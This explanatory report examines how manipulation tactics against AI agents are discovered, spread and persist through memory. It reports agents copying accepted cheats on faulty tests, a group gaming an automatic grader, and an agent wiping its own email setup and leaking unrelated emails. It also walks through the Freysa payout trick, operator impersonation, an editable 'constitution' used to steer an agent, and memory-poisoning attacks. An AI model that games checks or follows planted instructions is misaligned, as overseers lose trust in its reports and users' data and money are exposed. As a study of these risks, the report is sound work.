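Forum users mostly share tactics they believe work. In the Freysa contest of November 2024, players could also read attempts that had failed. They paid to send messages to Freysa, an agent that guarded a cryptocurrency prize and had instructions never to release it. Whoever persuaded it to release the prize would win.

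The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that 195 players made 482 attempts, an average of about two and a half each. The first message cost $10, and the fee rose by 0.78% with every message, to about $450 by the end. Most of the fees went into the prize, which reached $47,316, according to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*.

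The fee for each attempt made blind guessing expensive, but players could study the agent and hundreds of its refusals before spending anything. Starlog's summary of the game's code describes a single chat for all players, and Willison notes in *0xfreysa/agent* that anyone could also inspect the agent's instructions and source code.

The winner convinced the agent that its function for releasing money was meant for accepting money, and then offered a donation of $100. The agent called the function, which paid out the prize.

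It is unclear whether the winner built on earlier attempts. Willison extracted a log of what was probably the final exchange, published as *possibly the winning conversation*. Two of the seven messages before the winning one had already tried to reinterpret the same function. One argued that deciding on a transfer was different from approving it, and the other asked for a symbolic approval. The agent refused both. The winning message went further by giving the function an entirely different purpose.

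This looks like a third attempt at the same idea, and the winner could easily have read the first two. But everyone could also find the function in the public code, so three players might have separately thought of attacking it. The log doesn't include the players' names or reasons. The other five messages had little in common with the winning one. One player paid about $425 to send a toast to the other players.

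Only one player could win the Freysa prize, so anyone with a good idea had a reason to keep it quiet until they had used it. The first success ended the game, so nobody could copy it there. In an office, by contrast, a colleague who explains how to get a discount usually loses nothing, and the discount may still be available tomorrow. Freysa is therefore better evidence about how people learn from failed attempts than about how they copy successful ones.

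The developers held two more rounds soon afterwards. In the second, they capped the fee at $20, and The Block writes that a player won "in a similar way", without giving details. If so, the general idea from the first round worked again. In the third, players had to get the agent to say that it loved them. The developers hid its instructions at first and revealed them over seven days. A player won that round too, but because the task had also changed, the result can't show how much hiding the instructions helped.

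### Most people stop experimenting early

Ordinary users seem to experiment much less than the players of Freysa, who had paid to do it. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analysed 139,535 chatbot sessions by 7,955 users from April 2023 to May 2024. For the first message of each session, they separated what the person wanted from how they phrased it. Software turned each phrasing into a list of numbers so that the researchers could measure how much two phrasings differed. They counted a phrasing as new if it differed enough from everything the same person had used before.

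For the 2,032 most active users, the average number of phrasings after *i* sessions closely followed this curve:

phrasings ≈ 1.004 × ln(*i* + 0.768) + 0.450

The number of different tasks grew in a straight line instead:

tasks ≈ 0.645 × *i* + 0.898

After 20 sessions, the formulas give about 14 kinds of task but only three or four phrasings. People found most of their phrasings within about five sessions and then kept using them.

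Users' phrasings also did not become more alike. The average difference between two users' phrasings stayed at about 0.156 on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.08 to 0.11 between one user's successive sessions. The users were strangers with separate conversations, so they had little chance to copy each other.

Switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 disrupted users' habits, and they began to explore again. Upgrading an agent to stop one tactic may therefore lead users to look for others, as the newsroom reporter did after the shop's model and supervision changed.

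Zhu and colleagues studied phrasing and did not look for manipulation. Someone could use the same polite opening every day, then tell a different false story each time. Still, if most people soon stop experimenting even with harmless wording, probably only a few will keep testing an agent's limits for weeks.

Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks on the forums Shen and colleagues studied, 28 did so for more than 100 days and shared about nine each. The most active account refined and shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days and quickly adapted them to newer models.

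These findings suggest that a few explorers discover tactics and most other people copy them. This is an inference, because neither study observed a tactic spreading from the members who discovered it to the rest of their group.

Some of the forum data also suggests that discovery was not concentrated among a few persistent users. Most of the accounts (632) shared a jailbreak only once, but together they posted more than twice as many as the 28 persistent accounts, which posted about 250. Discovery was widespread if the occasional contributors wrote their own jailbreaks, but the case for concentration holds up better if they mostly reposted other people's. Post counts can't settle this, because an account that shares a jailbreak did not necessarily invent it.

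*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a survey, gives some idea of which users might discover manipulation tactics. People who considered themselves more knowledgeable about chatbots were more likely to jailbreak them, and very new and very long-term users did so more often than others. Their reasons included entertainment, curiosity about the limits and wanting particular information, each given by 13% to 14% of participants.

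If the inference is right, an office's results with its agent may depend heavily on whether it employs one or two such people. Two similar offices could then have very different results with the same agent, and a trial in one would be a poor guide to the other.

### When customers send an AI assistant

People get bored or embarrassed asking for the same thing repeatedly, but a customer can now have an AI assistant do the asking. Radar Digital's *Chinese store calls for end to repetitive negotiations with Qwen AI*, citing a *Beijing News* report of 16 November 2026, says that an online shop in China asked customers to stop using Alibaba's assistant Qwen to press it repeatedly for discounts. The shop said that it had nothing against ordinary haggling, but that the repeated requests were making it hard to serve customers.

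One buyer posted screenshots in which Qwen complimented the seller of a handmade pan and wished them prosperity. The buyer said the price fell from 210 to 180 yuan. In a case from *Guangzhou Daily*, a customer reported getting 200 yuan off a 2,099-yuan cleaning machine and a free gift. Nobody has independently confirmed either sale.

The roles were reversed from those in the office shops, with an AI system making the requests and the shop's staff apparently answering them. The case is still relevant to the first step, trying variations, because an assistant can keep asking with almost no effort from the customer, while the shop spends staff time on every request, even those it refuses. Compliments and good wishes are honest, and the operator's objection was to the number of requests.

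Assistants may not need to pass tactics to each other, and Radar Digital does not suggest that they did. If thousands of customers use the same assistant, a shop could face the same tactic from all of them without anyone having copied it.

### Do AI agents copy each other's tactics?

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, directly tested copying among AI agents, though the agents were co-workers writing code, not customers dealing with a shop. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, who were given programming problems that each included a faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade code written specially to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the fault.

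When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could open a record of what their teammates had submitted. When the record contained a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. In a later experiment, a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for a newer OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test every time.

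In one experiment, rejecting cheats did not stop other agents from learning from them. An AI reviewer turned down 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record cheated anyway. Vaid offers two explanations for the copying: an accepted cheat may work as permission, and any visible cheat shows a method. The second is relevant to an agent in a group chat, where everyone can see what a user tried even if the agent refused.

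A warning from an honest teammate in the team chat helped most when it came before the system had labelled the cheat as accepted. It reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. When the warning came after the label, 82% of agents still cheated.

The copying could also be very fast. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) quotes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked together on 71 mathematical problems. They had solved 37 correctly when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the remaining 34 marked as solved. By comparison, people on the jailbreak forums took weeks to move a jailbreak from one platform to another.

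Unlike these agents, customers' assistants work for different people, who may be competing for the same discount, and they normally can't read each other's negotiations. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence about copying than about how often an agent discovers a tactic on its own.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat later in the same conversation, but most of this effect disappeared when a new agent worked from their notes. Vaid gave some agents a second problem in the same conversation, this time with nothing in the record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose record had been empty from the start. When a new agent had to rely on the first one's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

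## How does an agent's memory carry one manipulation into the next?

The effects of a manipulation can outlast the conversation it happened in. The agent may have written a false claim into its notes or recorded a credit it should never have given. The next user then deals with a changed agent, even if they don't know anyone manipulated it.

This can happen in six ways, and an operator would have to undo each of them differently.

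| Route | What carries over | What would erase it |
|---|---|---|
| A long conversation | So many messages that the original instructions lose influence | A new conversation, or a reminder of the instructions |
| A note or memory file | A false claim recorded as fact | Deleting the note and every copy of it |
| A concession | An example that users can cite | Withdrawing it, although users will remember it |
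| A promise or credit | Something the agent still owes | Cancelling it, even if honest customers lose out too |
| A habit of reply | A pattern that the agent's earlier replies reinforce | Removing those replies and any notes about the pattern |
| Shared memory | One user's claim, which the agent applies to another user | Correcting the shared entry and whatever the agent did because of it |

### Six agents and twenty researchers

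The most detailed evidence comes from *Agents of Chaos*, the two-week trial in which twenty researchers tried to break persistent agents. Shapira and colleagues ran six agents on OpenClaw in February 2026. Four used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, separate from the researchers' computers. It had 20 gigabytes of storage and could run commands, use email and Discord, and edit its own instructions.

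Each agent had an operator, whom the study calls its owner. Other participants had no authority over the agent but could write to it.

OpenClaw stores long-term facts and preferences in one text file and running notes in a new file each day. When a conversation nearly fills the context window, the software prompts the agent to write down anything important, then compresses the conversation. The agents could also search their old notes, but in practice their memory between sessions was fairly unreliable.

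The researchers looked for examples of failure and did not measure how often failures occurred or document every failed attempt. Their setup also went against OpenClaw's security advice, under which its agents are not meant for use by several people and untrusted people should not have direct access to channels such as Discord. Following this advice would have prevented many of the incidents, but an office shop can't follow it because the shop exists to serve many people.

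### Long conversations

A language model reads its instructions together with the conversation so far. The instructions make up much of that text in a short exchange, but only a small part after hundreds of messages. Once the context window is full, the software drops older messages or replaces them with a summary. Andon Labs found that its shop agents could give customers false information about their orders when the correct information no longer fit in the context window.

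The company has also observed that stories built up over ten or more messages worked where one or two messages usually failed. In the newsroom, the story about a Soviet vending machine took more than 140 messages. A long conversation crowds out the instructions, but it also gives the user more attempts and more replies to learn from, and these observations can't separate the three effects.

In one case from Shapira and colleagues, each concession led to a demand for a larger one. The agent, Ash, had published an account of its first week that named six researchers without asking them. One of them, Alex, complained in the public channel. Ash apologised and offered to remove the name, but Alex said this was not enough. Ash then showed Alex the whole document, deleted the researchers' names from its memory files, offered a record of what it had removed, and eventually agreed to leave the server.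 It said more than a dozen times that it would stop responding, but it still replied whenever somebody new wrote to it.

Alex had a real grievance, and the first request was reasonable. The agent could not tell when it had done enough to make up for the mistake, but it did refuse to delete its entire memory file, even when several participants pressured it.

After more than an hour of pressure to leave, Ash's operator, Chris, told it in one message that the server was its own and that it should remove anyone who wanted it gone. Ash immediately replied that it would stay. Reminders about profit had similarly helped to correct the shop agents. But a reminder only works if somebody notices the problem, and it can't bring back what the agent has already deleted or given away.

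### False claims in notes

An agent's notes outlast the conversation they came from, and they often leave out what the agent would need to judge them later. If the agent writes "she is on the board" instead of "a customer says she is on the board", the note is a few words shorter but no longer records where the claim came from. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "memory laundering" for cases where summarising transforms contaminated content that the agent later reuses.

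The user can also supply a record of an earlier conversation that the agent doesn't remember. Just after midnight on 6 February, a researcher called Aditya complained to Ash that it had been losing emails. Ash apologised repeatedly for its faulty email system. At 8:43 that morning, in a new private channel, Aditya asked whether Ash remembered the conversation. It didn't, so Aditya pasted in the transcript. Ash read it and apologised again.

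Aditya then claimed to be running late because of the fault and asked for a list of all recent emails to find the right ones faster. At 8:56, Ash began to supply a file listing the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to Aditya. Ash later also handed over the contents of nine unrelated emails.

Ash was still vulnerable even though it had no memory of the night before. The transcript reintroduced its earlier apologies, and Ash had no record of its own to check the transcript against. Clearing the agent's notes would not have helped either, because Aditya had kept a copy.

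Experiments on false memories give more exact figures, mostly for deliberate attacks by outsiders. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) planted false memories about a user through documents the user asked an assistant to read. For the attack to succeed, the assistant had to store the false memory, find it in a later conversation and act on it. The table gives the results when each model managed its own memory. The last column covers later agent tasks on a related topic in which the false memory had come up.

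| Model | Stored false preferences or beliefs | Stored false memories about how to act | Acted on the false memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best mainly because it rarely stored false memories about how to act. When the model retrieved such a memory, it still acted on it 60% of the time.

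A false memory about how to act came up in at least 94% of later tasks on a related topic and at most 18% of unrelated ones. A false note about discounts could therefore go unnoticed for weeks and come up mainly when somebody asks for a discount. The full three-step attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of related agent tasks, depending on the model.

These rates are probably higher than an office worker could achieve, because Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find wording that made the assistants store what the researchers wanted. A simpler attack with a fake user review planted false preferences or beliefs in fewer than 5% of cases for both GPT models and never for Claude, but in 62% to 79% of cases for the other three models.

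The same study tested a defence against attackers who adapt to it. Optimised instructions against storing false memories reduced the rate at which Kimi K2.6 stored them to 6.2%. When the researchers gave the attack search access to the defence, the rate rose to 64.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored none of the false memories in either test.

Customers usually talk to an agent directly instead of planting documents. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes an earlier attack that needed only ordinary queries to the agent. The attack reportedly got more than 95% of its false entries into memory and succeeded more than 70% of the time on most datasets, though in largely idealised conditions.

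A user's own messages may still be a less effective way to plant false memories than other routes. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without defences and found that poisoned memories shifted 55% to 67% of answers towards what the attacker wanted. Entries that arrived through another agent or a tool worked more often than those from a user's message. In the newsroom, the forged board papers reached the CEO agent through the shop agent, though one incident isn't enough to tell whether this made them more convincing.

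Agents also don't always act on the false memories they retrieve. *MemoryDojo* (2026) tested agents that used a memory system called Letta against planted instructions. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the agent retrieved the instruction every time but did what the attacker wanted in only 15% of cases. With GPT-5.6-Luna, it retrieved the instruction in 72% of cases but did what the attacker wanted in 46%. An operator who measured only how often agents retrieved false entries would have wrongly concluded that GLM-5.3-Flash was the more vulnerable model.

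*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* tested 20 models and found that false facts in a model's memory faded when they conflicted with what it had learned in training, while false preferences and personas lasted. A model learns nothing in training about who sits on the board of an office shop, so the claims that matter most in an office are probably among those an agent can't correct from its own knowledge.

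Deleting the note may not be enough. After Ash removed the researchers' names from its files, another researcher, Adam, found that it still knew who Alex was because the names were still in the current conversation. Ash explained this accurately, but the explanation looked evasive and gave Alex another reason to press for more. To remove a false claim completely, an operator would have to check the main memory file, the daily notes, any summaries and the open conversations.

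### Concessions, promises and credits

An agent's concession to one user helps the next if the agent treats it as a reason to make another, as with the discounts in the first office shop. Customers who cite a real concession don't need to deceive the agent.

A concession doesn't necessarily make an agent more willing to agree to a different request. Jarvis, another agent that Shapira and colleagues studied, managed a mailbox for an invented person. It refused a direct request for a social security number in one of the emails, but it gave Aditya the whole email, including the number. The next day, Aditya claimed that a bank account number in the mail was wrong and asked Jarvis to correct the stored records directly, but Jarvis refused.

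Aditya argued that the agent had access to the files and that its makers had probably intended it to make such corrections. Jarvis kept refusing and said it would use only the normal email interface. The earlier success had shown Aditya what was in the mailbox, but it had not weakened the agent's resistance to changing it. This case involved one user and one agent, so it shows only that one concession does not always lead to another.

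After an operator withdraws a concession, such as a discount, users may still remember it or have a screenshot. Unless the agent has a record of why the operator withdrew it, a user can present the old discount as normal practice, and the agent can't tell that it was a mistake.

Once the agent has made a promise or issued a credit, nobody has to persuade it again. A customer with store credit, like the buyer in the happy hour, only has to spend it. Starting a new conversation doesn't remove the credit from the records, and cancelling all recent credits could also take money from customers who paid the proper price.

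A promise can do damage even when no money is involved. Natalie Shapira, who was not Ash's operator, asked Ash to keep a fictional password secret, and it agreed. She later pressed it to delete the email that contained the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested resetting its whole email account. After she approved this twice, it wiped its own email setup, but the email was still on the provider's server, and Chris had to reinstall the software.

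In the most elaborate case, a researcher named Negev persuaded the agent Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to it in its memory file, but the document was on an outside website where Negev could edit it. Negev later added a list of people to ban and special days on which agents should behave differently.

Ash refused to follow the new rules about half the time. Negev then reworded them, sometimes using the reasons Ash had given for refusing, until Ash complied. Ash tried to get other agents to shut down and removed several people from the server. It also gave the link to another agent without being asked.

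Negev could use the refusals to improve the next attempt, and with the link saved, Negev did not have to win Ash's agreement to the constitution again. Chris could have deleted the link from Ash's memory but could not have deleted the document. Any other agent that had saved the link would have needed the same correction.

### Habits of reply

A language model continues the text in its context, which includes its own earlier replies. Once an agent has answered twenty customers the same way, those replies serve as twenty examples of how to answer the next one. This probably helps explain why a shop agent kept adding trust scores to its messages after a customer asked for them.

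Andon Labs saw a similar process without any manipulation. Its agents' language became more grandiose over time, especially when they wrote to each other. In one shop, customers were waiting for refunds that the company's staff handled by hand, and the staff had not replied for some time. The CEO agent filled its reasoning with phrases about a "nuclear" crisis in its "empire". It also created many notes and tasks in the same style, most of them useless.

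In extreme cases, this language made the agents so agitated in tone that they stopped using their tools efficiently. Nobody caused this on purpose, but a customer who deliberately starts a habit in an agent could benefit from the same process.

Users' replies can also strengthen a habit. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes research in which agents repeated or assumed personal details from a user's stored profile. The user's reply then seemed to confirm those details, and the agent could add the reply to the profile.

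A habit that the agent has written into its notes, its instructions or a saved procedure would carry over into a new conversation, while one that exists only in earlier replies would not. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) compared harmful content hidden in the current session, in memory and in reusable skills, which are instructions that an agent saves for a type of task, and found that skills were the most vulnerable overall. This is plausible because an agent consults a skill to find out what to do, but may treat an ordinary memory as background information.

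### When one user's information reaches another

If several people share an agent, what it learns from one can affect another, even if everybody is honest. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital database. One user asks how many patients there were last year and explains that "last year" means the past twelve months. The agent stores this definition. Another user later asks the same question, meaning the calendar year, and gets the wrong number, without any sign that the agent has used somebody else's definition.

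Yang and colleagues ran the same tasks with and without the earlier user's information in an agent's shared memory. The agent, which used GPT-4o, completed all the chosen tasks correctly without that information, but 57% to 71% of the results changed when it was present. The researchers had picked tasks closely related to the earlier information, so these figures don't estimate how often such errors occur in ordinary use. GPT-4o is also an old model by 2026 standards.

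In a simulated Slack workspace, rewriting each conversation to remove personal preferences and local rules before storing it reduced the rate from 57% to 6%. In one of the medical databases, the rate fell only from 71% to 33%. The shared memory for that database included program code, which can preserve one user's choices even after the surrounding text is removed.

Newer models make similar mistakes under some conditions. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, with a memory that contained login details. When the memory held 763 logins from 99 simulated users, a search for relevant notes returned somebody else's login for about 85% of the apps a task required, but the two models tested in this setting rarely used those logins.

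The researchers then made the test harder by replacing the user's login for one app with another person's, worded as if it belonged to the user. All seven models used it, in 80% to 94% of runs, and in up to 43% of runs they changed something in the other person's account. One agent bought earbuds with another person's saved card and still passed every official check of whether it had done the task.

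Naming the owner of each login in the notes prevented almost all of this misuse. Models used the wrong account in 92 of 305 runs without the owner's name, and in 1 of 305 when the name was added to otherwise identical notes. But when the notes named the wrong owner, much of the misuse returned. A label therefore protects users only if the agent gets the owner's name from a reliable source, and a Slack name alone is not reliable.

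Labels seem to work less well for preferences. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) labelled each preference with the user it came from and told the agents that the current user's preferences took priority. Some agents still applied other users' preferences, such as one for business-class flights. An agent may treat another user's preference as a useful hint even if it recognises that it shouldn't use that person's password.

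These experiments show how false information could spread, but none of them followed a group of colleagues who deliberately planted it for each other to use. Such a group would also have to learn what the agent stores and when it retrieves it.

### Does memory also protect the agent?

An agent that remembers its users could learn which ones to distrust. If it keeps good notes, it might look more carefully at what a user sends after that user has deceived it once, as a shopkeeper would after accepting a forged letter from a customer.

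Shapira and colleagues saw this happen with Ash. Someone repeatedly asked it for sensitive information about other users, and Ash began to refuse all their requests. The person then changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's operator. Ash detected that the account's permanent ID had not changed and refused again.

The person then opened a new private channel under the false name. In that channel, Ash could not see the earlier conversation or its own warnings about this user, and it accepted the impostor as Chris. It followed instructions to delete its memory files, change its name and give somebody else administrative access.

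Several researchers had tried to impersonate the operator before one found this gap. The group used the method again nine days later, when Natalie Shapira posed as Chris and reported an invented emergency, which Ash then emailed to everyone on its contact list. The users had remembered the tactic more reliably than the agent had remained suspicious of it. The first attack had also erased some of the files where the agent could have kept a warning.

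Natalie had asked two other agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file, and only Mira had done it. When the agents compared their recent work in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira that Natalie's requests followed a pattern. She started with a conversation about research, then asked for a list of files, then asked the agent to move one. Mira agreed and said it would stop accepting such requests from Natalie. But the researchers found no record of the new rule in Mira's memory files, so it might not have lasted beyond that conversation.

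The rule also named one person, so it would not help much against a group, because a colleague could make the same request the next day. Saving Doug's description of the pattern would have been more useful, since it applied to anyone who tried the tactic.

An agent that remembers a pattern of manipulation may also distrust honest users who fit it. The agents Doug and Mira correctly rejected an email from a researcher who claimed to be their operator, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's accounts. But they also refused every alternative proof of identity and checked the claim by asking the Discord account that was supposedly compromised. If Andy really had lost the account, they would have trusted the impostor and kept Andy out. Another agent that had come to distrust a user answered a harmless request with a burst of messages.

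Newer models are better in some of these respects, but not consistently. In the tests by So and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 never used another person's login when it appeared in an ordinary note without the owner's name. GPT-6 Luna did so in 1 of 35 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 20 of 35. All four models used the login in most runs when the note presented it as the user's own. GPT-5.5 was no better than GPT-5.4 at rejecting false preferences and only slightly better at rejecting false memories about how to act.

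These experiments also provide little evidence about long conversations. Pulipaka and colleagues tested whether false preferences affected later chats, but each chat had only three to six turns. None of these studies repeated anything like the newsroom's Soviet story with a newer model.

Better handling of long conversations would probably make it harder to crowd out an agent's instructions, but it would do less to stop false notes and unpaid credits. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* found that agents could resist an attack within one interaction and still fall for it when the harmful content was already in their memory. A model that follows its instructions perfectly after a thousand messages may still honour a credit the customer never paid for if its records list it as paid.

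## What do players who hunt for weaknesses in games show?

The operators of the office shops did not publish how many manipulation attempts failed, but game servers record every match. Since 2017, researchers have more than once let large numbers of people attack the same AI player. These players were programs trained for a single game, not language models, and most are now several years old. But their results give clear figures on how often people beat one fixed system, how few could do it repeatedly, and what happened after a repair.

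### Three ways to beat a Dota 2 bot

In the online game Dota 2, each player controls a hero and tries to destroy the other side's buildings. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march from both bases along fixed lanes and fight when they meet. In August 2017, OpenAI presented a bot for one-on-one matches. It had learned mostly by playing against itself, and it beat several of the world's best players. One of them, Sumail, called it unbeatable after losing six times in a row.

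OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes an event at that year's championship where people played over 1,000 games against the bot, trying to beat it by any means. They found three types of exploit.

Some players lured the bot's creeps away by approaching them just as they appeared. The creeps gave chase, until dozens were following the player around the map. This left the bot's tower with few defenders, and it eventually fell.

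Others bought two items that made them much faster than the bot at the start. They could catch it and kill it early, then use that advantage to kill it again and win.

Several very good players killed the bot at the start with a blast attack called a raze. They had to land three to five blasts in quick succession, which takes a lot of skill.

Anyone who heard about the creep trick could probably have copied it, but hearing about the blasts would not have helped a weak player much. OpenAI doesn't say how many games people won each way.

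The bot was vulnerable because its practice games had not prepared it for such play. A few days earlier, the professional Pajkatt had beaten it by buying a healing item, a magic wand, unusually early. The bot was normally good at predicting who would win a fight, but it had never faced an opponent with an early wand. OpenAI added this purchase to the bot's practice games and expected a similar change to fix the three exploits from the event. In another case, according to OpenAI (2018), a test player kept beating the bot until the company added more random variation to its training.

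### 42 losses in 7,257 games

OpenAI's next system, OpenAI Five, controlled a team of five heroes. It beat the world champions on 13 April 2019, and from 18 to 21 April anyone could play against it online in an event called Arena. OpenAI wanted to find out whether people could exploit the system or beat it reliably (OpenAI, 2019).

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games against OpenAI Five, which won 7,215 of them (99.4%). In 3,140 of these wins, the human team had abandoned the game. Excluding those games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 and lost 42, a win rate of 99.0%.

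GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the first human victory came after 459 games. All 42 of the bot's losses were to 29 teams. Only four teams won twice in a row, and one team won ten games in a row.

According to ONE Esports, that team avoided large fights, where OpenAI Five was very strong, and attacked buildings along separate lanes. Buildings in Dota 2 are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, so the team stopped the bots' creeps from reaching the players' base. The players escaped by turning invisible, which the bots handled badly, and bought items that do extra damage to buildings. The bots were slow to defend their main building once it was exposed.

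The average win rate says almost nothing about this team. If every team had had the average chance of winning, 42 in 7,257 or about 0.58%, the chance of winning ten particular games in a row would have been

0.0058¹⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁻²³

This is far too small for luck to explain the streak. One team out of 3,193 caused almost a quarter of all losses. The average may be the right figure to watch for an operator whose visitors come only once, but a shop with the same few dozen customers every day could do very badly if one of them had a method like this.

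During the event, players compared notes on Reddit and Discord. The bots did not learn during Arena, as WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* points out, so every team faced the same version and could repeat whatever had worked. Even so, the ten-win streak was an exception. Greg Brockman of OpenAI told GamesBeat that the community had catalogued every weakness but found no exploit that was easy to carry out. The winning strategy probably spread so little because it needed five coordinated players who were already good at the game, though four days may also have been too few for others to learn it.

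OpenAI had already decided to retire OpenAI Five as a competitor, so nobody found out what would have happened over a month of Arena. The company later trained a new version from scratch that beat the old one in more than 98% of games, but that result doesn't show whether the new version was harder for people to exploit.

### A weakness that people learned from a machine

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and capture the opponent's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, first published in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

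The attacking program first learned to trick KataGo into ending the game too early. This almost always worked when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead. After the researchers blocked the trick with a hand-written rule and retrained the attacker, it showed displacement by finding a different weakness.

The new attack begins with a small group of stones that KataGo tends to surround. KataGo's stones form a ring around the group, and the attacker surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it. A human player would easily see the danger, but KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before it lost the ring, often just one move before.

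The attacking program won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo, which was set to play much better than the best human players. More computing time helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. The attacking program ranked as a beginner at ordinary Go after playing over 2,300 games on a public server.

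One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the trick without a computer's help. The researcher won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was the strongest bot on the server, and also won games after giving the bot three, five and nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with nine extra stones would beat practically any opponent. Other people later used the same attack to beat several other top Go programs.

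Many enthusiasts and professionals had been practising with KataGo for years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited this weakness. A large automated search found it, after which an expert could learn it just by studying some game records. Regular users of an office agent could similarly spend months without finding a tactic, then start using it as soon as an outsider publishes it. A long period without known exploits is therefore weak evidence that an agent is hard to exploit.

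### Repairs and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began setting up 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the improved program. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against improved versions, and it won 47% of 400 games with a slightly different form of the ring.

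Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The table shows how each did against earlier attackers and against attackers trained to beat it. "Visits" roughly means the number of positions the defending program examined for each move. KataGo needed no more than 64 visits to outplay any human in normal games.

| Repair | Losses to earlier attackers | Losses to newly trained attackers |
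|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions | None to the original attacker | 65% at 4,096 visits; 56% at 65,536 visits after more practice positions |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | A few percent | 81% at 512 visits to one attacker; 42% at 65,536 visits to another |
| A different type of neural network | 2.5% to the original attacker at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

Every repaired program lost many or most of its games to a new attacker. Most of the new attacks were again versions of the ring, with a different size or a different arrangement of stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to human players, but a program that had learned to handle one version could still lose to another. One attacker found a new kind of attack, in which it got KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason, then used the rule against repeating a position to stop KataGo from taking stones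 back. This worked in 91% of games at 512 visits, but much less often when KataGo searched further.

The repairs did increase the computing power needed for a successful attack, and the attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any attack that stays the same takes little computing power. But an attacker who could adapt often needed only a fraction of the computing power used to train the defending program, and a human expert could copy several of the new attacks.

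A newer design looks more resistant to attack, though it faced an easier test. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined two types of neural network so that the program would process more of the board at once. In a test using 24 games from the original attack, this reduced the attack's probability of success from 70% to 24%. However, they did not train a new attacker against their program, and earlier repairs also looked good until someone trained a new attacker against them.

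KataGo's developers released stronger versions in March and April 2026. The attacks described here all targeted older versions, so they don't show whether the ring still works. Greater strength in normal games is only weak evidence that it doesn't, because KataGo was already far stronger than any human when it first lost to the ring.

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because they expected it to be one of the easier places to make an AI system robust. The program plays far better than people, an attacker has a limited number of legal moves, and defending well never conflicts with playing well. A shop agent has none of these advantages. Customers can write anything they like, and an agent that refuses too much serves them badly. But a language model may generalise from one false story to another better than KataGo generalised from one ring to another, so the Go results alone can't settle whether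 a shop agent would be harder to defend.

### A profitable secret in EVE Online

People who attack a bot for fun often publish their tricks. A small group of players in EVE Online, an online game about trade and war in space, had a reason not to publish theirs. Players in the game run companies, called corporations, and pay each other in a currency called ISK. *War makes thieves and peace hangs them* (2009) is the fullest account, written by CCP Lilith, a pseudonymous employee of the game's developer, CCP Games.

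Corporations could build starbases with reactors that turned raw materials into more valuable goods once an hour. To save computing time, the software skipped any reactor with nothing feeding into it, since it could not be producing anything. But if a player cut the supply links of a running reactor, the software also stopped updating its status. The reactor still counted as having produced goods in the previous hour, so a new batch appeared in storage every hour without using any raw materials.

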